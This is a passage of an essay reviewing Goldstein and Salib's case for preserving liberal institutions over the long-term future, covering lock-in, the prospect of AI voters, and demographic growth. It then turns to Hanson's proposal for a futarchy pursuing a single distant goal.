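### Keeping liberal institutions

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democracy are the best way to manage even a far future with AI and space settlements. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth but did not foresee that liberal societies would respond with welfare states and ever higher wages. Similarly, they think nobody can predict how liberal institutions will solve future problems, and that people should choose good institutions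 instead of trying to choose a final state of the world.

Part of their case is that competition helps correct mistakes. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Losers accept defeat because they may win next time. Being able to correct mistakes is more valuable when people know less about the future.

They also offer a reason to expect moral progress. A group that isolates itself loses influence, while engaging with others exposes it to better arguments. For example, a prophet who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome arguments may die there without followers, but if he goes out to preach, he may meet someone who changes his mind. The Amish fit this theory poorly, because they have isolated themselves and hardly preach, yet their population doubles every couple of decades.

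Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had the uncontested economic and military dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance, and they doubt that people in a liberal society would agree to give it up. They also doubt that locked-in values would matter very much, because markets can serve people well even when those people are selfish. This argument relies on measuring welfare by how far people get what they want, and they accept that other theories of welfare would make lock-in more worrying. By their measure, a world where most people didn't want open inquiry could still be doing very well.

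Population growth creates a further difficulty. Goldstein and Salib worry that if AI systems could vote, anyone with enough computing power could produce loyal voters and win an election. They think human voters do not pose this problem, because children are expensive and parents have little control over their detailed political opinions. Parents can still pass on their loyalty to a party, however. Cahaner and Malach report that the two main Haredi parties in Israel raised their combined share of the vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022.

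Goldstein and Salib consider remedies for AI voters that include limiting their share of the vote, restricting their reproduction and giving them basic liberal values when they are made. The first two would be oppression if applied to a religious minority. The third would amount to compulsory civic education, which liberal states already practise in milder forms.

A constitution can also make some rights hard to change, but this delays a fast-growing group only briefly. If a group's size relative to everyone else doubles each generation, it grows from half of the voters to three-quarters in only about 40 years.

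Liberalism thus locks in elections, property and certain rights, and leaves open which values people hold and pass on. Courts and legislatures enforce it, but the people in them come from a changing population. Hanson expects liberal norms to fade once they no longer help countries to innovate. In reply to a related worry, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets would still distribute goods well if innovation ended. This is a reason to keep liberal institutions, but it does not show that people will keep them.

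However, liberalism can be the better bet even if it might not last. In one of their examples, a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and creating a future worth 50% of the best possible one, while liberal institutions are certain to create one worth 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt to seize power has an expected value of 10%. On these invented figures, liberalism would still be better if its chance of success were above about 22%.

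### One distant goal

Hanson prefers a large futarchy whose betting markets pursue a goal such as having a million people live in space. Preventing cultural drift would be a more natural goal, but he thinks people would abandon it as soon as it required real sacrifices, whereas they would be ashamed to give up a goal they held sacred. Curing ageing might also work, but preserving nature would not, because a declining civilisation can still preserve nature.

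This would lock in the goal and the government's authority to pursue it. Almost every other norm could still change, but the government would often decide how. Hanson says it might tax people for certain habits, or even make them watch films. He expects it to use the least noticeable pressure that works, and to fail if citizens refuse every kind of pressure. He thinks Westerners would find this especially hard to accept, because they believe nobody should interfere with their choice of values.

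The lock-in would also be temporary. Voters would need a new goal once a million people lived in space. Hanson claims only that his plan would prevent decline for the next few centuries.

If several countries had futarchies with different goals, cultures would still compete through their governments. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson predicts that countries with harmful goals would decay faster than countries do now, while those with adaptive goals could recover. He thinks the differences between them would help selection in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But he admits that governments have had to compete so much partly because they were weak. Competent ones could grow, form larger alliances and perhaps become a world government, which would leave much less competition. He can accept this because he values competition mainly as a means to survival, and he told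 Ivan that a new process for choosing norms could replace competition.

Reaching space would not necessarily save open inquiry. The Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in 1961 while censoring its newspapers and novels. Hanson could make open inquiry a second official goal, but he fears that every addition would make the main goal harder to reach, and that others would want to add democracy or gender equality. He would rather gamble that a civilisation which avoids collapse will keep more of its curiosity than the Amish or Haredim would. Open inquiry is what he most wants to save, but he would lose it if market prices indicated that it hindered the main goal.
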